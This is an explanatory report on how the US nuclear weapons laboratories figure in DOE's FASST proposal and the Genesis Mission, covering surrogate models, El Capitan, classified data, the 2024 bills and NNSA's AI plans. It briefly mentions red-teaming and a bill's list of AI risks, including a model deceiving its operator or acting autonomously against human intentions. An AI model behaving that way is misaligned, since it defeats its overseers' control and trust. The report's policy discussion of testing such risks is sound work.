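# The US nuclear weapons laboratories in DOE's FASST proposal and the Genesis Mission

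## The weapons laboratories' computers, data and AI plans before FASST

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns 17 national laboratories, and three of them design and assess the country's nuclear weapons: Los Alamos in New Mexico, Lawrence Livermore in California, and Sandia, which has sites in both states. In 2024 DOE proposed a multi-billion-dollar programme called FASST (Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology) to build AI for science, energy and national security. Congress did not pass the bill that would have authorised it. In November 2025 an executive order launched the Genesis Mission, a national AI-for-science effort that DOE leads and that shares much of FASST's aim. The weapons laboratories matter to both programmes because they already had very large computers, decades of secret data, and a 2023 strategy for using AI with both.

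The three laboratories come under the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency that Congress set up within DOE in 2000. Contractors run the agency's eight sites: the laboratories, four production sites and a Nevada site for specialised experiments. About 59,000 contractor employees work there, according to *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), a review by GAO, the audit office of Congress.

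An authorisation is a law that sets up a federal programme and caps its spending. A separate law, called an appropriation, provides the money, so a programme with only an authorisation has nothing to spend.

### Keeping weapons without testing them

Until 1992, the United States could resolve doubts about a nuclear weapon by testing one underground. It has since observed a moratorium on nuclear explosive tests, so NNSA has to vouch for ageing weapons, replacement parts and new designs without detonating any of them. This work is called stockpile stewardship.

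The moratorium is voluntary, and it looked insecure in autumn 2025, when President Trump told the Pentagon to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons" on the same footing as other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that DOE, not the military, tests nuclear weapons, and that later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary left unclear whether the order referred to nuclear explosions or tests of delivery systems. In July 2026, GAO described the United States as still observing the moratorium.

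Without nuclear tests, the laboratories have to calculate whether a whole weapon would still work. They inspect stored weapons for parts that have changed with age and measure how materials behave under shock, but these findings are not enough on their own. A 2023 National Academies study of NNSA's computing therefore put modelling and simulation at the forefront of stewardship, "especially since 1992".

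NNSA's Advanced Simulation and Computing (ASC) programme pays for these calculations. It dates from 1995, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Shaping the Future of Nuclear Security*, and it supplies the supercomputers, the physics codes and the specialists who maintain them. Demand for computing has always exceeded supply. The National Academies found that the largest single calculations can take weeks to months even on an exascale machine, which performs at least a quintillion (10^18) operations per second. Such long runs limit how many ideas a designer can try, which is much of the reason AI appeals to ASC.

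### What the data consist of

"Weapons data" covers several different things. The abstract of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Advanced Simulation and Computing*, ASC's plan for fiscal year 2025, lists previous nuclear tests, inspection of the stockpile, experimental research, and development and engineering programmes. The term should also include the output of simulations and the records of the production plants.

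The test records are the only direct evidence of complete weapons working, and the collection stopped growing in 1992. The United States carried out roughly a thousand nuclear tests from 1945 onward, a tiny data set by the standards of machine learning, and they were spread over many designs, purposes and generations of instruments.

Experiments add to the nuclear test record only indirectly. GAO describes three main kinds. Hydrodynamic experiments drive stand-in materials hard enough that they flow like liquids. Subcritical experiments compress real plutonium with high explosives but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. High energy density experiments recreate extreme temperatures and pressures in a laboratory, for instance with lasers. Each gives good data on part of the physics, but none can be a full-scale test under the moratorium.

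Inspection and production records contain few examples of any given defect because the plants make small numbers of unusual parts. In *AI for Security*, a Sandia presentation, Oldfield (2022) described the volume of data for detecting aged or counterfeit parts as "very low". Simulation output is the exception to this scarcity because ASC can produce as much as its computers allow, but every simulated result carries whatever errors the code contains.

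Much of this material is also Restricted Data, the legal category of classified information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons. Such information is classified from the moment it exists, without any official's decision. Only people with the right clearance and a need to know may see it, and only computers approved for classified work may process it.

Both the engineers who train a model on Restricted Data and the people who use it need clearances. A trained model can also reproduce parts of its training data, so it is prudent to treat the model itself as Restricted Data. An AI company can give the laboratories a finished model to adapt on their own classified machines, but its uncleared staff cannot examine the adapted version, find out why it fails, or use the improvements in a public product.

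### The 2023 strategy

ASC had a machine-learning initiative before the current wave of large language models. In 2022 Oldfield listed its aims, which included learning from sparse data, building physical constraints into models and making their results explainable. *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy* by Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues (2023) is the fuller plan. Its contributors came from all three laboratories and NNSA headquarters. NNSA's release page, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy 2023* (2024), is dated 11 March 2024, a few months before FASST became a public proposal.

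The plan has four investment areas. The first is applying AI to weapons work in partnership with the people who design, build and analyse weapons. The second is research on machine-learning methods for sparse data and tight accuracy limits, because commercial developers have little reason to do that research for NNSA. The third is data infrastructure, meaning storage, networks and training hardware that connect the sites. The fourth is the workforce, for which ASC has to compete with a much richer industry. Ahrens and colleagues write that outside investment in machine learning "far exceeds" what ASC can afford, so the programme plans to adapt industry's tools wherever it can.

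The proposed uses of AI are grouped by the stages of a warhead's life. In discovery, models would help predict the properties of new materials, such as explosives that are safer to handle. In design, fast approximations of the simulation codes would let designers explore far more options and optimise for cost, reliability and ease of manufacture as well as performance. In manufacturing, image analysis would screen parts for defects, much as it assists radiologists. For weapons in the stockpile, software would compare inspection data with a "digital twin", a computer model of the individual component, and flag anything out of specification.

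Ahrens and colleagues also propose using foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, at the surveillance stage. They would extend such models "with a corpus of classified nuclear weapons data" so that the models can process technical documents and help find the root cause of a defect. A related project for fiscal year 2024 was a knowledge assistant for weapons designers, which would give new hires easier access to earlier work. This seems a sensible place to begin. A wrong answer from an assistant wastes some time, but a designer can check it against the source document, which makes it easier to catch than a wrong prediction of how a part will behave.

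Training a model on data from the whole complex requires access to data held at separate sites in incompatible formats. The strategy proposes a federated system in which each site keeps its own storage and sets its own formats, security and retention rules, while common software interfaces let users elsewhere find and read the data. Where a collection is too large to move, the computation runs where the data are stored. Ahrens and colleagues considered a single interface for everything probably unachievable. Leaving control with the sites suits a system built on need-to-know, but it leaves open who may train one model on several sites' secrets. The complex has since moved somewhat towards central facilities. Lawrence Livermore now hosts the primary data centre for the Enterprise Secure Network Hub, a centralised classified computing environment for the weapons complex (Lawrence Livermore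 National Laboratory, 2026).

The strategy is cautious about trusting AI. NNSA already checks that its simulation codes solve their equations correctly (verification) and that the results match reality (validation), and it estimates the remaining uncertainty. Machine-learning models have no settled equivalent. Until they do, Ahrens and colleagues would restrict AI in high-consequence decisions either to validated solutions or to a workflow with a human in the loop. This rule keeps people in charge of unproven tools, but it does not guarantee a human check on every use, and there is no stated test for when a tool can be used without one.

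The National Academies similarly concluded that AI would most likely complement physics simulation, not replace it, and that NNSA could neither dismiss the technology nor pivot to it entirely. That conclusion was about the methods of 2023. AI has improved greatly since then, but the shortage of full-scale test data has not eased.

### What a surrogate model costs, and where it fails

The fast approximations in the design stage are surrogate models, which are machine-learning models trained on simulation results to predict what the simulation would give for new inputs. Ahrens and colleagues cite surrogates up to 1,000 times faster than direct simulation, with limited loss of accuracy. They also note that training typically takes tens of thousands to millions of samples, which come from the slow simulation code that the surrogate is meant to replace.

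If one full simulation takes 1 unit of computing, one surrogate prediction takes 1/1,000 of a unit. With N simulations in the training set and M design evaluations to run, the surrogate route takes N + M/1,000 units, while simulating every design directly takes M. The two are equal when M = N ÷ 0.999, so the surrogate breaks even when the number of design evaluations almost exactly equals the number of training runs.

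*Meaningful uncertainties from deep neural network surrogates of large-scale numerical simulations* (2020) provides a realistic N from laser fusion. Its surrogate was trained on 92,630 two-dimensional simulations of one class of experiment at the National Ignition Facility, Livermore's giant laser, with nine inputs varied across the simulations. The table applies the formula to that training set and to a smaller and a larger one.

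| Training simulations | Evaluations to break even (about) | Cost of a million evaluations by surrogate | Compared with a million full simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,010 | 11,000 | 91 times cheaper |
| 92,630 | 92,723 | 93,630 | 11 times cheaper |
| 1,000,000 | 1,001,001 | 1,001,000 | no saving |

The headline speed-up hardly affects the break-even point. With a surrogate only 10 times faster than the code, the middle row would need about 103,000 evaluations instead of 92,723. Whether a surrogate saves computing time depends mainly on how many training runs it needs and how often people will use it afterwards. These figures leave out the work of training and checking the network, which would raise the break-even point somewhat. Using old simulations the laboratories already have would lower it.

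A million evaluations is a realistic number, since trying just five values for each of nine inputs takes 5<sup>9</sup>, or nearly two million, combinations. The trained model also shortens the wait for each result, which totals of computing time don't show. If each simulation takes an hour, the 92,630 training runs would take more than ten years one after another, or about four days on a machine that runs a thousand at once. After that, the model takes 3.6 seconds for each new design. Getting results in seconds instead of an hour changes how someone can explore designs, even where the total saving in computing time is modest.

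Accuracy is the harder problem. Spread evenly over nine inputs, 92,630 simulations cover fewer than four values per input, so the surrogate must interpolate across large gaps even within the range of its training data. Outside that range it must extrapolate, and the search for a better design often leads there because it tends to push inputs towards extremes that nobody has simulated. *Co4ICF* (2026), a study of laser fusion, describes how a surrogate can fit its training data and still violate conservation laws, particularly in the unfamiliar regions that optimisation leads to. An optimiser looking for the highest score can easily settle on a design whose performance the model overestimates. To reduce these errors, the study penalised physically impossible predictions during training and included unusual laser pulses in the data. This rules out some errors, though a prediction can respect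 the physical constraints and still be wrong.

Running more simulations does not correct errors in the simulation code. Livermore physicist Brian Spears told the laboratory's magazine (2024) that training on simulations can produce a "perfect surrogate" for the code, but that this is not good enough because the code does not fully predict the experiment. His team therefore retrains part of the network on experimental results. Oldfield presented a similar approach to modelling materials at Sandia, which keeps the traditional physics model and uses machine learning only to estimate its error, because purely data-driven models need large training sets and do not generalise.

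The best public evidence for such hybrids comes from fusion. *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecast that ignition was the likely outcome of the December 2022 shot, which became the first to achieve it. The shot released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser energy. One correct forecast is weak evidence, although it was for a result that no earlier experiment at the facility had achieved. The fusion researchers could also test their forecast by firing the laser, whereas weapons designers can check parts of a prediction by experiment but not the performance of a complete weapon. Still, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Deep learning-based surrogate models outperform simulators and could hasten scientific discoveries* reports that the fusion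 methods were already starting to be used in weapons physics design and uncertainty estimates.

### El Capitan

Running tens of thousands of simulations takes a large machine, and ASC's main one is El Capitan, at Livermore. Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the chipmaker AMD built it with the laboratory and NNSA, and all three weapons laboratories share it. When Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024) unveiled it in November 2024, it was the fastest computer on the TOP500 list, the standard ranking, and the first exascale system dedicated to national security. Its theoretical peak is 2.79 exaflops, or 2.79 quintillion calculations per second. On the ranking's benchmark, which measures how fast a machine solves a large set of linear equations, El Capitan now reaches 1.809 exaflops, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). China's LineShine overtook it in June 2026 with 2.198 exaflops,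 and the top ten had not changed when TOP500 (2026) published its November list.

El Capitan's main purpose is weapons certification, the formal judgement that a weapon will work as intended. It can model weapons in fine detail and run enough variations to estimate how uncertain a result is. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) also lists fusion research, the behaviour of materials under extreme conditions, nonproliferation and counterterrorism among its uses.

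The machine was first used for open science, including a prize-winning tsunami warning system. Salem (2024), in *Wrap up*, reported that in December 2024 Livermore officials expected it to enter the classified network in mid-March 2025. A Livermore official has since confirmed to AFCEA, a defence electronics association, that it has moved to classified operations. ASC can therefore run AI on Restricted Data there, next to the simulation codes, but uncleared university researchers and AI company engineers, whose skills ASC's strategy relies on, cannot log in.

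## The 2024 FASST proposal and its fate in Congress

ASC's 2023 AI strategy covered only nuclear weapons work. FASST grew out of a broader plan that the three weapons laboratories drew up with three of DOE's science laboratories, and it would have cost far more than ASC could spend.

### From workshops to a public proposal

In summer 2022 DOE held a series of workshops on AI for science, energy and security. The organising committee had one member each from Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Sandia, Argonne, Lawrence Berkeley and Oak Ridge. The resulting report, *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security* (Carter, Feddema et al., 2023), has a chapter on NNSA and covers six uses of AI. ASC already had plans for two of them, surrogate models and foundation models. The other four are control of complex machines, robotic laboratories, programming, and inverse design, which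 starts with the desired properties and searches for a material or part that has them. *DOE Labs Pitching Major AI R&D Initiative to Congress* (Taylor, 2023) describes one idea in the report as using AI-generated designs as a starting point for new nuclear weapons.

Laboratory staff took the plan to Congress that summer. Rick Stevens, who heads computing research at Argonne and became one of FASST's main advocates, took part in a briefing for the whole Senate. He expected the programme to be several times the size of the Exascale Computing Project, the $1.8 billion effort behind DOE's first three exascale machines. But Congress had just capped federal spending, and Taylor quotes Dan Reed, the chair of a DOE computing advisory committee, as saying that only emergency appropriations outside the normal budget could pay for it.

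In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI required DOE to work with outside partners to build foundation models for science, energy and national security. DOE had to do this with its existing funds, as Stevens pointed out in *‘AI for Science’ Initiative at DOE Gains Traction* (2024), a report by the American Institute of Physics' news service. DOE announced FASST in May 2024, published a roadmap in July and asked for public comments in September.

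### The four pillars

The first of FASST's four pillars was AI-ready data: scientific records cleaned, labelled and converted into a form a model can train on. The weapons laboratories would supply their classified weapons data. The *Department of Energy AI Act* (U.S. Senate, 2024), the bill to authorise FASST, calls NNSA's collections the world's "foremost datasets" on nuclear deterrence and strategic weapons. That may well be true, but only the simulation output is plentiful.

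The second pillar was frontier-scale computing. A diagram in Stevens's *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology* (2024) shows "DOE and NNSA Exascale Systems" underneath all the planned models, so the weapons laboratories' main contribution would have been El Capitan. But El Capitan could not have met much of the demand, because its primary use is weapons certification and Stevens thought that building the models might "completely consume" the two exascale machines at DOE's science laboratories. FASST therefore needed new supercomputers, and the Senate bill provided for both classified and unclassified ones.

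Under the third pillar, which covered safe, secure and trustworthy models, the weapons laboratories would help build models for national security and test AI for dangerous abilities. NNSA had already begun this testing under the 2023 executive order. The testing included red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

Under the last pillar, applications, laboratories would adapt the general models to particular jobs. *AI for Science, Energy and Security*, an October 2023 slide deck by Stevens, Carter and colleagues, lists the weapons uses as faster design and analysis for modernising the deterrent, quicker certification and cheaper manufacturing. Quicker certification is the most ambitious of these while the testing moratorium lasts. Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* named stockpile modernisation as an area where AI could be applied first.

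### Open models, secret models and the data between them

Stevens planned two families of foundation models, one for open science and one for national security. Both would be trained on general text, computer code and scientific data, and laboratories would then tune them for specific tasks. His slides outline eleven possible models, on subjects from particle physics to the electricity grid. The "Nuclear Security Model" would cover nuclear physics, reactors and security protocols, and its uses would include nuclear energy and nonproliferation. The outline does not mention weapons design, although another slide reproduces the four investment areas of ASC's strategy. The public plan therefore gave much more detail about the open models than about the secret ones.

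The proposal was also vague about the data. In the September request for comments, the Department of Energy (2024) counted "classified and unclassified scientific data" among the assets FASST would use, and asked how to work with companies, universities and other partners. In July, *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2024) had promised AI-ready data from DOE's user facilities, the large instruments that it opens to outside researchers. Neither document explains how partners could work with classified records. DOE did not say whether weapons data would stay at each site or go into a common collection, who could train a model on them, or whether any part of such a model could leave the classified network. The request's questions about data cover open-sourcing scientific collections and which scientific and energy data to convert first,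 but not classified material.

Outside experts did raise problems with keeping sensitive models and data in one place. Divyansh Kaushik, a technology policy consultant, told Axios that keeping all the classified models at DOE could give adversaries "a single point of attack". SIIA (2024), a trade association of nearly 400 software and information companies, warned that owners of sensitive data often refuse to pool them. It recommended privacy-enhancing technologies, which allow a model to be trained on several owners' data while each owner keeps control of its own. These technologies would suit the weapons sites, but they protect data mainly during training, and secrets could still leak through the finished model.

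SIIA also complained that DOE's laboratories keep data in incompatible systems and make little use of commercial cloud computing. It wanted common standards and more classified work on commercial clouds, some of which can already handle secret data. Some of its members would presumably profit from that, but ASC's own strategy also describes incompatible systems at the weapons sites.

DOE first set a deadline of 11 November 2024 for comments, then reopened the comment period until 17 February 2025, citing "overwhelming public interest" in its *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI for Science* (2024). The administration that issued the request had left office by the new deadline.

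### The argument for government expertise

DOE's case for FASST was partly about governing AI. Stevens argued that regulators would need deep technical knowledge independent of the companies they regulate, and that DOE could provide it as a "trusted neutral party". A year earlier he had said DOE was probably not the right body to lead on monitoring and regulation. The two positions are compatible if DOE's scientists test models and give advice while another agency makes and enforces the rules.

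The argument is strongest for nuclear weapons. A tester cannot judge whether a chatbot has given away something useful about weapon design without knowing the right answer, which may be Restricted Data. AI companies cannot hire people to do this without the government's help. But the laboratories can test a company's model without building a rival to it. People who have trained large models probably understand better how such models fail, which is a reason for DOE to train some models of its own, though not necessarily at the frontier. DOE would also be a less neutral tester if it depended on the same companies as partners and suppliers.

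Lawrence (2024) made a more modest version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence for Mission*, a Los Alamos presentation from that December. Lawrence wanted the laboratory to have enough expertise to apply industry's tools and solve the problems that industry won't.

### Cost, staff and the lead of industry

Stevens gave no cost estimate when he presented FASST in May 2024, saying only that it would fit within the $32 billion a year that a bipartisan Senate roadmap had proposed for non-defence AI. DOE's budget request for fiscal year 2025 included $455 million for AI. Kaushik thought the programme would need tens of billions of dollars over five years. Dabbs (2024) pointed out in *DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research* that Congress would have to find the money in an election year.

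The programme would also need "on the order of 2,000 more staff", Stevens told the advisory committee, with about 100 people to develop and evaluate each foundation model. Eleven models would take 1,100 of them, presumably leaving about 900 for preparing data and other work. Adding 2,000 people to the 40,000 scientists at the national laboratories would be an increase of only 5 per cent, but it would be hard to recruit them in competition with richer AI companies and, for the classified models, to get them security clearances. Stevens expected that once the models were running, DOE would need enough computing for about 200,000 researchers to use them every day.

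DOE responded to doubts about the cost by arguing that industry would not do this work. Stevens said that companies were interested in AI for science but "can't afford to do it". Helena Fu, who directed DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, told Axios that FASST would concentrate on problems that the private sector won't or can't invest in. This argument is convincing for weapons work, which depends on Restricted Data, but less so for science in general. Lawrence began by telling his audience that industry "has led the way on AI for science", citing climate, materials and protein folding.

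The most detailed criticism came from Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who had left a DOE laboratory and now worked on AI infrastructure in industry. In his public reply to the request for comments, *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt, align, or...* (Lockwood, 2024), he argued that DOE could no longer shape the market for computer chips. Four customers accounted for almost half of Nvidia's quarterly revenue, and each bought on a scale beyond DOE's means. He also thought DOE was too slow. Its Frontier supercomputer took four years from the call for bids to its first appearance in the TOP500 ranking, while xAI and Nvidia took a comparable machine from first rack to first job in under three weeks. The three weeks leave out planning and purchasing, but the gap is still large.

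Lockwood's best point was that DOE used "foundation model" to mean two different things. Its speakers talked about models with trillions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), but the successes they cited came from scientific models that had only a few billion and took a couple of hours to train. Only the first kind needs enormous machines, so the cost of FASST depended heavily on which one DOE wanted. The Senate bill leaned towards the large kind. It defined a foundation model as having at least tens of billions of parameters, which would have excluded many of the small scientific models, and counted anything above a trillion as frontier AI.

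### The Senate and House bills

In July 2024, Joe Manchin, who chaired the Senate energy committee, and the Republican Lisa Murkowski introduced the Department of Energy AI Act (S. 4664). It would have written FASST into law, with components that match the four pillars, and it defined DOE as including NNSA. Brandon Williams, a New York Republican, and Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, introduced the House bill, H.R. 9671, in September. As introduced, the *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024) would have expanded an AI research programme that Congress had set up at DOE in an earlier defence law.

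| | S. 4664 as introduced (July) | S. 4664 as reported (November) | H.R. 9671 as introduced (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for the AI programme | $2.4 billion a year for five years | No figure | $300 million a year for six years |
| Total | $12 billion | No figure | $1.8 billion |
| Research centres | At least 8, with at least $30 million a year each | At least 8, no figure | At least 2 |
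| New researchers | At least 500 | At least 500 | Hiring allowed, no number |
| NNSA | Included in the definition of DOE | Included in the definition of DOE | Not among the offices named |

The House bill proposed a much smaller programme. DOE's $455 million request was 53 per cent more than it had spent on AI in fiscal year 2023, which implies spending of about $297 million that year. The House bill would therefore have authorised roughly what DOE was already spending. It covered national security applications and classified computing, so it did not exclude the weapons laboratories, but it gave them no particular role. Even the Senate bill required only a quarter as many new staff as Stevens had estimated.

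S. 4664 also included a programme to evaluate and reduce the risks of AI, in consultation with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other departments. DOE would have had to categorise the risks, including a model's ability to produce classified information, help generate nuclear weapons information, deceive its operator or act autonomously against human intentions. The programme put the argument about expertise into legislative form, and the nuclear work would naturally have gone to the weapons laboratories. The bill did not require companies to submit their models for testing.

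The version that Manchin's committee reported on 21 November kept the programme, the centres and the risk work but removed the $2.4 billion, the minimum for each centre and a rule reserving 10 per cent of the money for training. It added a section on screening laboratory visitors from countries such as China and Russia, with "such sums as may be necessary" to pay for it. If this version had passed, FASST would have had a legal basis, but its size would have depended entirely on later appropriations.

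The trade group SIIA endorsed both bills. The mechanical engineers' society ASME and a coalition of science and engineering organisations backed the House bill, according to ASME's *Science Committee Advances Key Energy Bills*. The House Science Committee approved an amended H.R. 9671 by voice vote a week after its introduction. Axios' *House Science advances two AI bills* (2024) described the vote as a step towards passing AI legislation in the session after the November election. Neither bill got further than committee approval, and both lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

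The legislative record contains no reason for the bills' failure. S. 4664 most likely ran out of time, since it reached the Senate calendar six weeks before the end of the Congress. The House and Senate bills also proposed annual funding that differed by a factor of eight, until the Senate committee removed its figure. Both lead sponsors then left Congress. Manchin had not run for reelection, and Williams lost his seat and later became head of NNSA.

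The laboratories were still planning for FASST after the bills died. *FASST & Related AI Initiatives* (Hoisie, 2025), presented at Brookhaven National Laboratory three days after President Trump took office, divides $2.4 billion a year among the four pillars. A later slide replaces each sum with a question mark. The presentation then outlines a "FASST 2.0 concept" that lists nuclear threats and advanced deterrence technologies first and omits the climate and clean-energy models of the 2024 plan. The first step in the new strategy was to give DOE's scientists access to leading AI models, beginning with one from OpenAI.

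## The Genesis Mission and the weapons laboratories' part in it

A week after Hoisie's presentation, OpenAI announced an agreement to put one of its reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, on Venado, an Nvidia-powered supercomputer at Los Alamos. Researchers at all three weapons laboratories would share it. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) described the deal as part of OpenAI's effort to work with the new Trump administration. The laboratories would run a company's finished model on government hardware, whereas FASST's planners had wanted DOE to build its own large models.

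OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) lists mostly civilian uses, such as treating disease and protecting the power grid. For nuclear security, the company promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice from OpenAI researchers with security clearances. These researchers could give OpenAI some idea of how its model behaves on classified work. The company did not say how many cleared researchers there would be or who would decide disputed uses.

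By August 2025 Los Alamos had moved Venado to a classified network and installed OpenAI's o3 model. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) named plutonium ageing, a central question in stockpile stewardship, among the machine's new applications. The arrangement had therefore extended to stockpile work within seven months, before the Genesis Mission existed.

### What the order requires

President Trump signed Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), on 24 November 2025. Under the order, the energy secretary carries out the mission within DOE, while the president's science adviser provides general leadership and coordinates the other agencies. Energy Secretary Chris Wright put Darío Gil, his under secretary for science, in charge. The technical director is Brian Spears, the Livermore physicist who worked on the ignition forecast.

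The secretary's main task is to build the American Science and Security Platform, which has six components:

- supercomputers and secure cloud computing for training and running models
- AI frameworks, including agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own
- computational tools such as simulations, predictive models and design optimisers
- foundation models for particular scientific fields
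- secure access to government, proprietary, open and computer-generated data
- equipment for automated experiments and manufacturing.

The order names neither NNSA nor weapons data. Its closest reference is to "production plants, and national security sites", which it lists among the resources the mission will combine. The same day, however, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) included the safety and reliability of the nuclear stockpile among the mission's aims and quoted Brandon Williams, the former congressman who now runs NNSA. Williams (2026), in *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, wrote that Genesis would use the government's classified datasets and that its stockpile work would include improving warhead designs.

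The order mostly handles secrecy by requiring the platform to meet existing rules on classification, cybersecurity and supply chains. For outside partners, the secretary must write standard agreements on sharing data and models, settle who owns the resulting inventions, impose "uniform and stringent" controls on access, and vet users. The order sets no deadline for these partner rules. FASST had left open who could train one model on several sites' secrets, and the order leaves that question to the secretary.

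It does set deadlines for building the platform, although several of them produce only internal documents.

| Deadline | Task | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days (23 January 2026) | Send the White House at least 20 national challenges | DOE published 26 on 12 February |
| 90 days (22 February) | Identify available computing, storage and networks | Internal task, no publication required |
| 120 days (24 March) | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more | Internal task, no publication required |
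| 240 days (22 July) | Review robotic laboratories and production facilities | Internal task, no publication required |
| 270 days (21 August) | Seek to demonstrate an initial capability on at least one challenge | DOE showed the platform on 22 July |
| One year (24 November) | Report to the president | DOE published a fact sheet; the report need not be public |

*DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026) is the source for the challenges' publication date, which is nearly three weeks after the deadline. However, DOE may have sent its list to the White House earlier.

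DOE can fairly claim to have met the 270-day target, because the order only told it to "seek to demonstrate" a capability. The demonstration was a pre-recorded video, which disappointed some of the audience, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026). It showed users signing in once, choosing a commercial model and connecting it to simulation agents and laboratory datasets. This is useful for a university team that would otherwise have to negotiate with each supplier and laboratory. A video is weak evidence of how well the service works, though, and the data are far from ready. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, quotes Gil as saying that making existing datasets usable for AI still needs "a huge amount of effort".

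The mission has much in common with FASST, but it has a different legal basis and relies more on commercial models.

| | FASST (2024) | Genesis Mission (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Senate and House bills, neither of which passed | Executive order |
| Money | $2.4 billion a year in the Senate bill as introduced | None in the order; depends on appropriations |
| Structure | Four pillars | Six platform components and a list of national challenges |
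| Models | DOE builds its own, up to frontier scale | DOE builds scientific models and gives users access to commercial ones |
| NNSA | Inside the Senate bill's definition of DOE | Not named in the order |
| Testing AI for dangerous abilities | Part of the Senate bill | No equivalent in the order |

The omission in the last row is a real loss. The order's security rules protect the platform from intruders and leaks, but they do not require anyone to find out what the models can do. The weapons laboratories had a stronger claim to that work than to anything else in FASST.

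### NNSA's questions to industry

NNSA asked companies and universities for ideas one week after the order. The request's aims included "accelerating nuclear weapons development timelines" and better nonproliferation work (NNSA, 2025). It was largely about how to use AI on classified systems, whereas DOE's 2024 request about FASST had included no specific questions about classified data.

NNSA's *Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security* (2025) asked about four subjects, including classified development and data curation, and separately about cost. On classified development, it asked which models and cloud services could run in secure environments and how to connect them to NNSA's existing supercomputers. On data curation, it asked how to clean scientific records for training, build searchable classified collections, and anonymise sensitive data. Anonymising will probably help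 little with weapon designs, because the secret is often the dimensions and materials themselves rather than a name that can be removed.

On model enhancement, NNSA asked how to combine general-purpose AI with specialised models that use its own data, and how to work with partners to develop "self-improving" models for physics and engineering. "Self-improving" could mean anything from routine retraining on new experiments to a system that directs its own training. In its 2023 strategy, ASC wanted validated solutions or a human in the loop for high-consequence decisions. Either kind of self-improving model is hard to reconcile with that strategy, because each change to the model could invalidate earlier checks. On partnership, NNSA asked how its sites should work with outsiders and who should govern shared data.

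Replies were due on 23 January 2026, but NNSA began a pilot with Amazon's cloud business, AWS, earlier that month, according to FedScoop's *NNSA taps AWS for $10M Genesis Mission pilot*. The pilot cost $10 million, within a $30 million contract expected to run until 2027, and the money came from NNSA's weapons activities. A spokesperson described it as a way to "rapidly validate core AI concepts" in a classified cloud and to inform the design of the broader effort. A small trial is a sensible way to learn, but it also means that NNSA's early lessons about classified clouds will come partly from one supplier with an interest in the larger contracts that may follow.

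### Weapons work among the national challenges

DOE's February list, *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, includes challenges on integrating design and production for nuclear deterrence and on "removing red tape" in the nuclear enterprise. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International counted three of the 26 challenges as concerned with nuclear weapons and deterrence. DOE and other agencies later expanded the list to 33. Three challenges in the new version, DOE's *Genesis Mission*, deal directly with making weapons, and another three cover nuclear emergencies, tracing nuclear material to its source, and detecting secret weapons programmes.

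The first weapons challenge is to design components and complete systems, conventional and nuclear, in months instead of years. AI agents would turn a list of requirements into a simulation, generate the mesh (the grid on which the code solves its equations), propose the most informative tests and sort the results for experts. Much of this is tedious preparation that an engineer can check, so it seems a good use for AI.

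The materials challenge is riskier. It would link simulations, robotic laboratories and production-line sensors, partly to develop plutonium purification methods in days instead of months. It is also meant to catch defects during production and so "significantly reduce the need for extensive qualification testing". A model's predictions would then replace some physical evidence, even though the plants have few recorded defects to train it on.

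The third weapons challenge covers the path from experiments to production and maintenance. AI would help plan scarce experiments and use historical stockpile records to compare designs, judge whether the plants can make them, and plan evaluations. Weapon professionals would stay responsible for high-consequence judgements, much as the 2023 strategy proposed. But if AI produces many more options on a much shorter schedule, those professionals will have less time to examine each one.

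Williams wants to go beyond the planned warhead upgrades and develop "prompt, precise, and proportional" weapons quickly enough to influence adversaries. He denies that this would feed an arms race, arguing that rivals will see less point in seeking an advantage if the United States can answer quickly. But the challenge on weapon design cites adversaries' intent to accelerate their own programmes as a reason for the United States to move faster. It is not obvious why rivals would not also speed up in response to a faster United States.

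### The open project awards

In its first large round of Genesis Mission awards, in July 2026, DOE selected 278 projects, 87 of them led by national laboratories, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). Los Alamos leads seven and Sandia six, and none of these 13 appears from its title or description to be weapons work.

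Los Alamos leads seven projects, including work on nuclear fuel qualification, fatigue in fusion materials, underground fractures and water prediction (Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Department of Energy Genesis Mission funding awarded to seven Los Alamos projects*, 2026). Sandia leads six, including projects to map critical minerals while drilling, model clouds, and build a foundation model that helps scientists design experiments and test theories against evidence (Sandia National Laboratories, *Sandia selected to lead six Genesis Mission projects, partner on 17 others*). Livermore leads ten, on subjects from fusion to biology (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, *AI at LLNL*). Together the three laboratories lead 23 projects, about 8 per cent of the July total and about a quarter of those led by national laboratories.

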